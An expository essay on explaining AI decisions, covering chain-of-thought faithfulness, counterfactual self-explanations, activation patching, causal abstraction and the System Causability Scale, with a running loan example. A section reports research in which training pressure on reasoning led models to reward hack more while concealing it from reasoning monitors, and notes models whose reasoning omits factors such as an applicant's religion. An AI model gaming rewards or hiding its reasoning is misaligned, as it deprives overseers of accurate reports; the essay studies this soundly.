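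I'm cautious about the size of these gaps. Each preference had two sides, and the answers took the planted side only 43% to 58% of the time. Some answers may have matched it by coincidence, in which case there was no tailoring to report. If preferences in search results influenced fewer answers, that alone would widen the gap.

### What an omission shows

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents the planted-hint test as a causal diagram. The paper argues that the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought when reasoning is faithful, but can also influence it directly when reasoning is unfaithful. The clearest failure occurs when a hint changes the answer but leaves the reasoning nearly the same.

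The loan pair from Arcuschin and colleagues doesn't fit that picture. The sentence about religion changed both the reasoning and the decision, and the new reasoning may well have produced the new decision. Religion could have influenced the decision entirely through the written reasoning without being named there as a factor. So the diagram can show a model relying on its written reasoning even when someone reading that reasoning would miss what influenced the decision.

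*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) draws a similar distinction in defence of chain of thought, arguing that it can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is right if a faithful explanation may be incomplete. But people who want to contest a decision need a complete explanation, as Baron argued about counterfactuals, so leaving out the hint fails them even if the rest is faithful.

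We can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. The size of the effect varied greatly between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and other work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

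Planted hints may also make the problem look more common than it is. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for misleading reasoning on naturally worded questions and found that it occurs but is rare. The paper recommends using written reasoning to flag unreliable answers, not to certify good ones. That seems a sensible rule for the bank. An auditor who reads "the applicant's religion is a concern" has reason to question the decision, but she can't clear the model just because no such statement appears.

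### Penalising the written reasoning

Training models not to write down bad reasons can make their written reasoning less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the training also put pressure on the written reasoning. Researchers looked for reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

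Suppose the number of hacks grew in line with those signs. For every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them not mentioned in the reasoning, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who relied on the reasoning would have seen the count fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that the training was working. In a comparable run where the training signal did not depend on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions.

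Models' reasoning may become harder to follow even without such pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Models that predict text better are also better at reasoning without writing, and further training by reward can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect stand-ins, but expects written reasoning to become less informative as models grow more intelligent.

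### Predicting the model from its own explanation

We can judge an explanation by what it lets a reader predict, rather than by whether it mentions the right factor. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, apply simulatability to language models in this way. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model would answer related questions, or says that the explanation doesn't settle it. The explanation is general if it lets the person make predictions about many different cases, and precise if those predictions are right.

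An explanation can cover many cases without being accurate, and vice versa. "I refuse anyone with less than 30,000 in the bank" covers many applicants, but if the model followed the bank's formula, this explanation would wrongly predict a refusal for someone with 25,000 and a salary of 100,000. "I refuse anyone with exactly your figures" would never be wrong, but it would be almost useless because it covers so few other applicants. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adds a necessary comparison by having the predictor guess first without the explanation and then with it.

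Asking the model for a counterfactual explanation of its own decision is a stricter request. If the model follows the bank's formula, it may propose an edit too small to change the decision, such as a balance of 26,000, which would still score −20,000. It may also propose a needlessly large edit, such as a balance of 200,000.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) tested whether seven models could revise inputs from six datasets to change their own answers, for instance by rewriting a maths problem so that its answer would become 25. All but one of the models could consistently produce a revision, but whether they then gave the intended answer depended heavily on whether the original answer and the revision request were still in the context. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) therefore tests each edit in a fresh conversation, so that the model's earlier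 text can't influence its answer, and concludes that such self-explanations are unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also checks whether the edits change the evidence that people consider relevant. It scores this separately from whether the edit changes the answer, because a model may base its answer on something people wouldn't.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to odd behaviour that models show unprompted, rather than to planted hints. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the values 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When an automated investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, which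 showed that the original names had caused it. Each investigation ran 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about one or two dollars.

They then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their own behaviour. The trained models did substantially better on new cases, including planted hints, which were not part of the training. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. The yes-or-no results are encouraging but limited, because a person has to propose the edit before the model can judge it, and anyone with access to the model could run the edit instead. The models might also have learned general facts about what influences language models, without any special access to their own workings.

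### Swapping internal activations

The developer can also investigate the model without relying on its stated reasons. In activation patching, she runs the model on one input and saves an activation, one of the numbers that a layer produces and passes on. She then runs it on a second input, replaces the matching activation with the saved one, finishes the run, and measures how much the output changes.

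Suppose the bank uses a tiny network with two internal units. The first holds the salary and the second holds five times the balance. The network adds them and subtracts 225,000, which gives the same score as before. Our applicant, with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000, scores −25,000. A second applicant, with a salary of 70,000 and a balance of 30,000, scores −5,000. The bank refuses both.

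If we run our applicant's file with the second applicant's value in the second unit, the score is 75,000 + 150,000 − 225,000 = 0, and the network grants the loan. Since both applicants were refused, the second unit must be carrying the savings from one file to the other, and not just a verdict.

A different network could give each applicant the same score as the first network but compute it differently. If its first unit holds the salary plus three times the balance, and its second unit holds twice the balance, the same swap gives 150,000 + 60,000 − 225,000 = −15,000, a refusal. The swap therefore distinguishes the two networks, which no test that changes only the application could do. We needed the same kind of test in Beckers's example of two screeners, Billy and Cindy, to find out that Billy had rejected someone for being religious.

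Swapping activations yields causal evidence because it intervenes on an internal variable. Reading activations without changing them yields much weaker evidence. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model three tools that describe another model's activations and asked it to predict which edits would change that model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with the tools than when it saw only the conversation. The descriptions often mentioned both the edited factor and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions identified the factor as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The researchers excluded activation patching because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result.

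Swaps can also mislead because they can put the network in a state that no real input produces. And replacing the part that was responsible for an output may change nothing if a second part would do the same job.

### Causal abstraction

Explaining a network takes more than a list of swaps and their effects. Causal abstraction, a theory developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, defines when a simple causal model is a correct account of a network. Researchers propose a model with a few variables and assign each internal variable to a place in the network. Whenever they swap an activation there, they make the corresponding swap in the simple model. If the two outputs always match, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match.

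We might explain the first loan network as calculating the salary a person would need, 225,000 − 5 × balance, and granting the loan if she earns at least that much. We assign "required salary" to the second unit. The second applicant's required salary is 75,000, which is what our applicant earns, so this account predicts a loan after the swap. It correctly predicts the result of this swap and every other swap of that unit. The account fails for the second network because it predicts a loan where that network refuses one.

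But another account also passes for the first network. In this one, the network works out the balance an applicant would need, (225,000 − salary) / 5, and grants the loan if she has it. This time we match the required balance to the first unit. If we replace the value of our applicant's first unit with the second applicant's, the required balance becomes 31,000 and the account predicts a refusal. The network does refuse the loan, with a score of 70,000 + 125,000 − 225,000 = −30,000. Both accounts therefore have an accuracy of 100%, although they differ on whether the network derives a required salary from the savings or a required balance from the salary.

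Even the second network no longer fails if we assign the savings to a combination of its two units. A swap then also has to add 15,000 to the first unit, three times the 5,000 difference in balance. The score is 165,000 + 60,000 − 225,000 = 0, as the first account predicted. The test becomes easier to pass as we allow more ways of matching variables to activations.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found this kind of ambiguity at every stage. Several circuits (subsets of a network's connections) could reproduce the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms could match the network perfectly under swaps, and a single algorithm could match it in several places. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that an account is the only correct one.

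One reply is that this does little harm, because our two loan accounts predict the same decisions and a developer could use either. I think that is right for prediction, but she might also want to know which internal quantity to monitor, and the accounts differ on that. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria, which would leave fewer candidates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) raises a separate difficulty, which is that causal abstraction between two models does not come in degrees. It compares networks using the ways a network might implement an interpretation, which avoids having to interpret each network fully first.

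Even if someone found the one correct account of a large language model's decision, it might involve thousands of activations that people have no words for. Karvonen and colleagues met a mild version of this problem when a small change in a prompt changed the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. The name change certainly had a cause, but they didn't expect it to be predictable from anything a reader could currently put into words, so they left such cases out of their test.

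## Causability: measuring whether an explanation conveys causes

A description of a network that lists thousands of activations could be true and still teach its readers nothing. Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist at the Medical University of Graz, proposed causability as a measure of what readers gain from an explanation. *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Holzinger, Langs and colleagues, 2019) defines it as how far an explanation brings a human expert to "a specified level of causal understanding". The definition also takes into account how effective, efficient and satisfying the explanation is for a particular use.

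Holzinger and colleagues modelled this definition on usability, which measures how well a product works for the people who use it. Usability researchers studying a ticket machine, for example, ask whether particular travellers can buy the right ticket with it, how long this takes, and whether they are satisfied with the experience. Holzinger and colleagues ask whether an explanation has an adequate level of detail (effectiveness), whether it takes minimal time and effort (efficiency), and how satisfactory it is for making a decision (satisfaction).

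The specified level of understanding for our applicant might be that she can predict which applications the bank would accept. We could give her ten invented applications, count her correct predictions, time her, and ask whether she was satisfied with the explanation. Counting correct predictions tests effectiveness more strictly than asking about the explanation's level of detail, since a detailed explanation can still leave her with false beliefs.

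Causability is easy to confuse with causality and explainability. Causality is a relation between events or variables, such as a pay rise and the savings that follow from it. Explainability, as Holzinger and colleagues use the word, is a property of a system and concerns which parts of the input or the model contributed to a prediction. Unlike these two, causability depends on a person understanding something.

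They call causability "a property of a person", but their definition describes how well an explanation works, and elsewhere they propose it as a measure of the interface that presents the explanation. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) also uses the word for both the user's causal understanding and the quality of the interface. The definition makes most sense if causability is a relation between an explanation, a reader and a task. The bank's developer and our applicant could learn different amounts from the same sentence, so a bank that reports a causability score should also report who gave it and what they were trying to do.

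The definition also does not specify which causes the reader should understand. Holzinger and colleagues illustrate Pearl's three levels by asking what a feature on a tissue slide indicates about a disease, whether a treatment will cure the patient, and whether the treatment caused the cure. These questions are about the patient, but a doctor might also want to know what caused the model's output.

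### A causal model or a translation

According to Holzinger and colleagues, measuring the causability of a machine's statement requires either that the explanation rest on a causal model, which most machine-learning algorithms don't have, or that someone define a mapping between the machine's model and a human one. When people explain their own statements, they already use concepts that other people share.

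The mapping is simple for the bank's formula, because "salary" and "balance" mean the same thing in the formula as they do to the applicant. It is harder for the network in the last section, where one unit held the salary plus three times the balance. The applicant has no name for that sum, so someone would have to translate it.

Plass and colleagues describe a medical case where the translation is available. Pathologists estimate how fast a tumour is growing from the percentage of its cell nuclei that stain positive for the marker Ki-67. A program that makes the same estimate can show on the slide which nuclei it counted as positive and which as negative, so a pathologist can check each one. Plass and colleagues want pathologists to be able to correct the program by clicking on the cells it got wrong.

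Holzinger and colleagues don't give a general procedure for defining such a mapping, but causal abstraction could provide one. Holzinger (2021) points out in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* that understanding also depends on what the reader already knows and expects. Even a correct mapping may therefore not be enough. In conversation, people can tell from each other's faces whether they are being understood, and Holzinger expects future interfaces to use emotion detection for a similar purpose.

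Some researchers connect causability with the algorithm more than with the reader. Chou and colleagues use the word in the title of their review, but they mainly criticize counterfactual algorithms for lacking a formal theory of causality. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* discusses Holzinger's questionnaire under the heading "Causability" and then turns to "causal AI", which combines machine learning with causal reasoning. According to the survey, measuring how well explanations convey cause and effect may not be enough for medical decisions that depend on what an intervention would do.

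An algorithm can have a causal model without giving its users any causal understanding. If the bank added the savings equation to its formula and printed both for the applicant, she would have a causal model of her salary, her savings and the decision, but she might not understand a line of it. She can, however, learn a cause of the output from a counterfactual search that uses no causal model of the world.

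### A pathologist's account and a heatmap

To show what a human explanation looks like, Holzinger and colleagues asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis based on a liver biopsy. The diagnosis was steatohepatitis, an inflamed fatty liver, with mild scarring and an overall picture that fitted alcoholic disease, and it ended with the question "History of alcohol abuse?"

The pathologist gave about a dozen findings as his reasons. The basic architecture of the tissue was intact, and the inflammation was confined to certain areas. Fatty change affected about 30% of the tissue. Some liver cells had ballooned and contained clumps of protein called Mallory-Denk bodies, and white blood cells surrounded most of these cells. When asked about liver pathology in general, he described a long routine that starts with the size and staining of the specimen, moves on to the architecture at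 low magnification, and ends with individual cells and their contents.

A heatmap from an image classifier would colour the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's output. It might highlight the ballooned cells, but a pathologist would have to work out whether their size, their contents or the white blood cells around them had mattered. The heatmap could not show that the tissue architecture was intact, or that someone should ask about the patient's drinking. Plass and colleagues add that users often don't know enough about the techniques behind heatmaps to recognise their limits.

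The heatmap and the pathologist's question also concern different causes. Ballooned cells may be a cause of the network's output, but in the patient they are an effect of the disease. The pathologist asks about alcohol, which may have caused the disease but isn't visible on the slide.

But the pathologist's list contains almost no causal statements either. It consists of observations, and the causal links between them are part of what Holzinger and colleagues call the human model of liver pathology, which experts acquire through training and experience. Another pathologist can supply those links, but a patient would learn very little from the list. This fits the paper's stated scope of explanation between peers, such as physicians discussing a report, rather than teaching. A year later, Holzinger's definition replaced "human expert" with "user", which extends it to people like our applicant.

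The heatmap is also easier to check. We can blot out the ballooned cells in the image and run the network again to see whether they affected its output. We can't do this with the pathologist, who would remember the original slide. His list might not match what led him to the diagnosis, and Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't always explain their decisions.

### The System Causability Scale

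*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) turned the idea into a questionnaire, the System Causability Scale (SCS). The SCS is based on the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke created in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

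For example, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, two cholesterol measurements, blood pressure and use of medication for high blood pressure.

| | Statement, in short | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The data included all relevant known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
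| 2 | I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3 | I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4 | I needed no support to understand the explanations | 5 |
| 5 | The explanations helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6 | I could use the explanations with what I already knew | 3 |
| 7 | I found no inconsistencies between explanations | 5 |
| 8 | Most people would learn to understand them very quickly | 3 |
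| 9 | I needed no further references, such as medical guidelines | 4 |
| 10 | I received the explanations promptly and efficiently | 5 |

The ratings add up to 43, so the score is 43 / 50 = 0.86. The lowest possible score is 0.2, because every statement gets at least 1 point. Someone who is neutral about every statement gives a score of 0.6.

Only statements 1 and 5 mention causes. Suppose the bank tells our applicant that her application is in category C and that it doesn't lend to category C. The message is prompt, consistent and easy to understand, and a longer version is available. If she rates statements 1 and 5 at 1 and all the others at 5, the score is (2 × 1 + 8 × 5) / 50 = 0.84, almost the same as the Framingham tool's, although she has learned nothing about why she was refused. An explanation rated 5 on both causal statements and 1 on all the others would score only 0.36.

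The two causal statements also have problems. Statement 1 is about the data, so a better explanation of the same model might not improve its rating. Statement 5 doesn't specify which causes, or test whether the user has understood them correctly. Suppose the risk tool predicts a higher risk for patients on blood pressure medication than for untreated patients with the same blood pressure. One doctor might realise that the medication is a sign of a long-standing problem, while another might conclude that it is harmful. Both could strongly agree that the explanation helped them to understand causality.

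All ten statements rely on self-reports. Holzinger and colleagues write that they want to measure "the user's perception of an explanation's utility". The scale therefore measures perceived understanding, which can change while demonstrated understanding stays the same. Adding explanations to a system's output had this effect in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026).

The wording may also inflate the scores, because agreeing with any statement raises the causability score. In Brooke's usability questionnaire, by contrast, half of the statements are criticisms, such as that the system is unnecessarily complex. Someone who answers "agree" to everything gets a usability score of 50 out of 100 but a causability score of 0.8 out of 1.

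The limitation Holzinger and colleagues emphasise is that the ratings are ordinal, which means they put answers in order, but the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". An explanation that gets 4 for all ten statements has the same score as one that gets five 3s and five 5s. If the step to "strongly agree" is larger, the second explanation did better. Holzinger and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong statistics for such data can lead to wrong conclusions.

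Combining the ratings into one number is also questionable. The original paper cites an analysis that split the usability scale into two parts, usability and learnability. *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, a later paper by the researchers who did that analysis, recommends treating the scale as a single measure, but that doesn't settle whether ratings of explanations should be combined. A checklist for doctors, the *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, also uses rating scales, but warns that a total across distinct attributes gives only an overall impression.

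### The case for a quick instrument

The usability scale became popular because it is simple, and by October 2019 the book chapter describing it had almost 8,000 citations. Holzinger and colleagues hoped that a similar tool would allow a quick check of whether an explanation suits its purpose. Hospitals can't run an experiment every time a developer changes a screen, so a form that a few doctors can fill in is more practical.

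*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) points out that both scales put brevity ahead of absolute validity. This matters less when the answers are only a starting point for an interview. In the study *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, researchers gave experts an adapted version after each round of working with a software agent, then used the answers to ask more detailed questions in interviews. An interviewer can start with a low rating on one statement, even if the total score means little.

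### Evidence that the scale works

The survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) describes the System Causability Scale as validated and increasingly popular. Rinderknecht, von Winning and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed validation among these studies in *Modification and Validation of the System Causability Scale Using AI-Based Therapeutic Recommendations*. They wrote 40 fictitious but realistic cases of urological cancer and collected treatment recommendations from hospital tumour boards and from ChatGPT-4. Two specialists rated each recommendation without knowing its source.

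The specialists largely agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.90 for the boards' recommendations and 0.74 for ChatGPT-4's. But Rinderknecht and colleagues counted ratings up to one point apart as agreeing, which makes agreement easier. Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people's answers to different items rise and fall together, was above 0.9.

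This partly answers the example of the category C letter, because it suggests that people rarely rate the causal statements very low and the rest very high. But consistent answers don't show what the scale measures. Rinderknecht and colleagues also adapted the scale for treatment recommendations by rewriting every statement except the fourth. Statement 1 was now about patient-specific factors, and statement 5 was about whether the recommendation was explained and made transparent, so neither mentioned causes any more. When the specialists rated the same recommendations again two weeks later with this version, the agreement between the two versions was 0.93.

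Rinderknecht and colleagues treat this as evidence for their new version. It is also evidence against the original as a measure of causal understanding, because removing the references to causes made hardly any difference. The specialists may have been judging only whether each recommendation was good. The boards' average score on the new version was 0.992 out of 1, so the answers also had little room to differ.

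Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, translated the scale into Italian and asked 15 experts whether each statement was necessary. They calculated a validity ratio:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here n is the number of experts who called the statement necessary, and N is the total number of experts. The ratio is 1 if all the experts did and 0 if half did. Attanasio and Mortezapour required a ratio of at least 0.49, so they removed statement 8, about whether most people would learn quickly, which scored 0.08. They therefore divide the total by 45 instead of 50.

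Statement 5, on causality, had the lowest ratio (0.55) of the statements Attanasio and Mortezapour kept. A panel of 15 experts couldn't have produced this figure, because 11 votes would give 0.47, which is below the limit, and 12 would give 0.60. Some experts may have skipped the question, or the figure may be wrong. Either way, the experts were less convinced that the statement on causality was needed than the one on prompt delivery, which had a ratio of 1. Attanasio and Mortezapour haven't yet tested whether people give similar answers on different occasions, and they recommend using the scale with caution.

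### What a score of 0.74 means

In *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations of a Machine Learning Web-Based Tool* (2022), Alabi, Almangush and colleagues used the scale to evaluate their own website, which predicts whether early tongue cancer will return. Of 16 people invited, 11 replied: five cancer researchers, three machine-learning researchers, a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon. The average score was 0.74, which Alabi and colleagues took as a sign that the site explained its predictions well. They suggest redesigning or retraining a tool that scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and doing both if it scores below 0.5, but they don't derive these limits from any measure of understanding.

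A later study suggests that such a score means little without a comparison group. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Some players saw only the recommended move, while others also saw the concepts behind it, such as the total of their cards. Players who had the more accurate model but saw no explanations still rated its explanations at 0.74, the same score the cancer website received.

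The highest score, 0.78, came from players who had the same model and saw its concepts. They also chose the best move more often (91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players without explanations), so the higher score may reflect a real benefit. But each player rated only one version, and the score was only 0.04 above the 0.74 that players gave when they had no explanation.

Furby and colleagues also tested 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease, whose average score was 0.68. The paper treats 0.68 as average for the SCS, but that benchmark comes from the usability scale, where 68 out of 100 is average. Because the two scales have different minimums, a usability score of 68 corresponds to about 0.74 on the SCS. The experts' 0.68 corresponds to a usability score of 60, which is below average.

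### Letting experts ask "what if?"

Holzinger (2021) calls heatmaps and similar methods a promising first step, but argues that experts need to be able to question the system. A pathologist might ask why the cells are smaller and closer together, or what would happen if they were slightly bigger. Holzinger suggests generating many counterfactuals, linking them in a graph, and summarising them as a decision tree that the expert can study and correct. Plass and colleagues likewise want interfaces that answer "why" and "what if" questions on demand.

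A what-if question lets the expert test the comparison she cares about on the model, whereas a heatmap shows everyone the same thing. But the answer applies only to the model. If she enlarges the cells in an image, she finds out what the network would return for that image, not what would happen to a patient whose cells grew. Similarly, our applicant could type in a higher salary, but the bank's model wouldn't add the savings that a real raise would bring.

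Furby and colleagues tested a simple version of such an interface. Skin experts diagnosed ten images with help from a model that was right about seven of them. The model showed which visual concepts it had detected, and the experts could move a slider for each concept to see how this affected the model's diagnosis. Seven of the 12 experts used the sliders. They made 93 adjustments, 14 of which changed the diagnosis.

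On images where experts used the sliders, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time, compared with 81.8% on the other images. Furby and colleagues think the sliders helped the experts trust the model about as much as was warranted, but the experts may have used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis. Experts who used the sliders were hardly more accurate in their own diagnoses (78.6%) than those who didn't (78.0%).

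The total questionnaire score can be misleading because adding up ten ratings can hide a difference in one of them. Experts who had used the sliders gave statement 5, on understanding causality, an average rating of 3.33, compared with 2.60 from those who hadn't. But their total scores were almost the same, 0.68 and 0.67, because the experts who hadn't used the sliders gave higher ratings to other statements, such as needing no support and no further references. With so few experts, the difference on statement 5 could be due to chance, but if it is real, the sliders helped people feel that they understood causes.

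An interface like this could also test understanding directly by having the expert predict what the model will do before showing the answer to a what-if question. The share of correct predictions would measure demonstrated understanding of the model, and comparing it with the expert's rating of statement 5 would show whether people who feel they understand the causes actually do.

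## What experiments show about users' understanding

To test whether an explanation gives people understanding, researchers have to decide what someone who understands a model can do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose treating understanding as a set of abilities, since researchers can observe abilities and different people need different ones. They sort them into six groups, which we can apply to the loan:

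- **Recognising:** the applicant knows that a score of −25,000 means a refusal.
- **Assessing:** she can tell when something is wrong, for example that the bank used an incorrect balance.
- **Predicting:** she can work out what the model would do with other applications.
- **Intervening:** she can find a change that would get her the loan.
- **Explaining:** she can describe how salary and balance produce the score.
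- **Designing:** she could write a suitable formula herself.

The later abilities tend to be harder, but people can have them without the earlier ones. A developer who can explain every term in the formula may know too little about lending to assess whether a refusal was reasonable. The applicant mainly needs to assess the decision if she wants to contest it, and to intervene if she wants the loan. An explanation could therefore help her contest the decision without helping her get the loan, or the reverse.

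Most experiments use one or more of five tests:

| Test | What people do | What success doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output on new cases | That they know the reasons for it |
| Counterfactual simulation | See the output for one case, then predict it for an altered version | That they could find a useful change themselves |
| Error detection | Notice when the model is wrong | That they understand the model, since they may just know the subject |
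| Decision task | Make a decision with the model's help | That they did more than follow good advice |
| Rating | Report how well they understand or how satisfied they are | That they can do anything new |

The two simulation tests measure understanding of the model most directly, but a careless design can make them too easy. Suppose we show people our applicant's Shapley values, −5,000 and −25,000, along with the average score of +5,000, and ask what the bank decided. They can answer correctly by adding the three numbers, even if they couldn't predict the decision for any other applicant. Researchers therefore have to test people on different cases from the ones they explain.

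People can also predict a model's answers well by answering the question themselves. If a model correctly labels 81% of film reviews as positive or negative, a reader who labels them all correctly will match the model 81% of the time without knowing anything about it. To prevent this, researchers can choose cases so that the model is wrong on half of them. They also need to measure how well people predict the model without an explanation.

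### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few papers include any of these tests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people. Another 109 had not, and 16 were off topic.

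That percentage is probably too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" close to words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues argue that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people.

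Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 machine-learning conference papers and found that a higher share, but still only 11%, included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Their survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they questioned about a recent project, only four had run a user study, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

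Many user studies are weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most lack a comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing useful. Most also use participants and settings that differ from those the method is meant for. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues counted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many simply asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

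### A readable model that people could predict

The better experiments gave mixed results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear formula like our bank's. Some participants saw a version with two features (number of bathrooms and floor area), and others saw a version with eight. Some could read the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

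In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned each one's actual price. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who could read the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they did not follow those predictions more closely than others did, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. On the two unusual apartments, people who could read a formula were worse at correcting the model's mistakes than people who couldn't.

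The later experiments suggest why. In the third, people estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who could read the formula became better at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, the disadvantage of the readable formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. The researchers conclude that the formula probably gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the strange combination of rooms.

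These experiments complicate the case for readable models. Rudin's engineers found errors in their data by reading their models, but they were experts on a long project, while the participants here were members of the public doing a short online task. A readable formula lets users look for mistakes, but they still have to know where to look, and a warning about unusual cases may help them more than the formula.

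### Which explanations help people predict a model?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested post-hoc explanations in a similar way. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared LIME, anchors, similar examples from a model built around typical cases, step-by-step paths to a counterfactual, and a combination of all four.

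In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. Next they studied the same 16 cases with explanations and made their predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted the output for an altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers balanced the cases so that guessing the true answer would not help students predict the model's output.

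Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for the census data. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, and showing similar examples raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, each with a margin of error of about 9 points. No other method produced a clear improvement, whether the researchers grouped the results by type of data or by type of test. With twenty comparisons in total, we would expect about one to look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error are also wide, so a larger study might have found benefits that this one missed.

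One example shows how a true explanation can be unhelpful. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor for this decision was the word "bittersweet". Students had to predict the model's rating of an altered review, which replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. An anchor describes what the model does when its condition holds, so it gave the students no information about the altered review, which the model rated as negative. Across all explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were correct after the students had seen explanations.

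The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model had made its decision. For the census data, the combination of all four methods got an average rating of 5.1, among the highest, but improved the accuracy of students' predictions by only 0.3 percentage points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after explanations they had rated more highly. For the census data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points, so a small relationship is still possible.

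### When the test replaces the real task

Researchers often use a proxy task, such as predicting a model's output, because it is easier than studying a real decision. In *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues found that results on a proxy task did not carry over to actual decisions. They compared deductive explanations, which invite people to reason from a general rule to the case, with inductive ones, which invite people to reason from particular cases to a general pattern. In the proxy task, people preferred and trusted the inductive explanations more. When they had to make decisions, they preferred and trusted the deductive ones more, but noticed the system's errors more often with the inductive ones.

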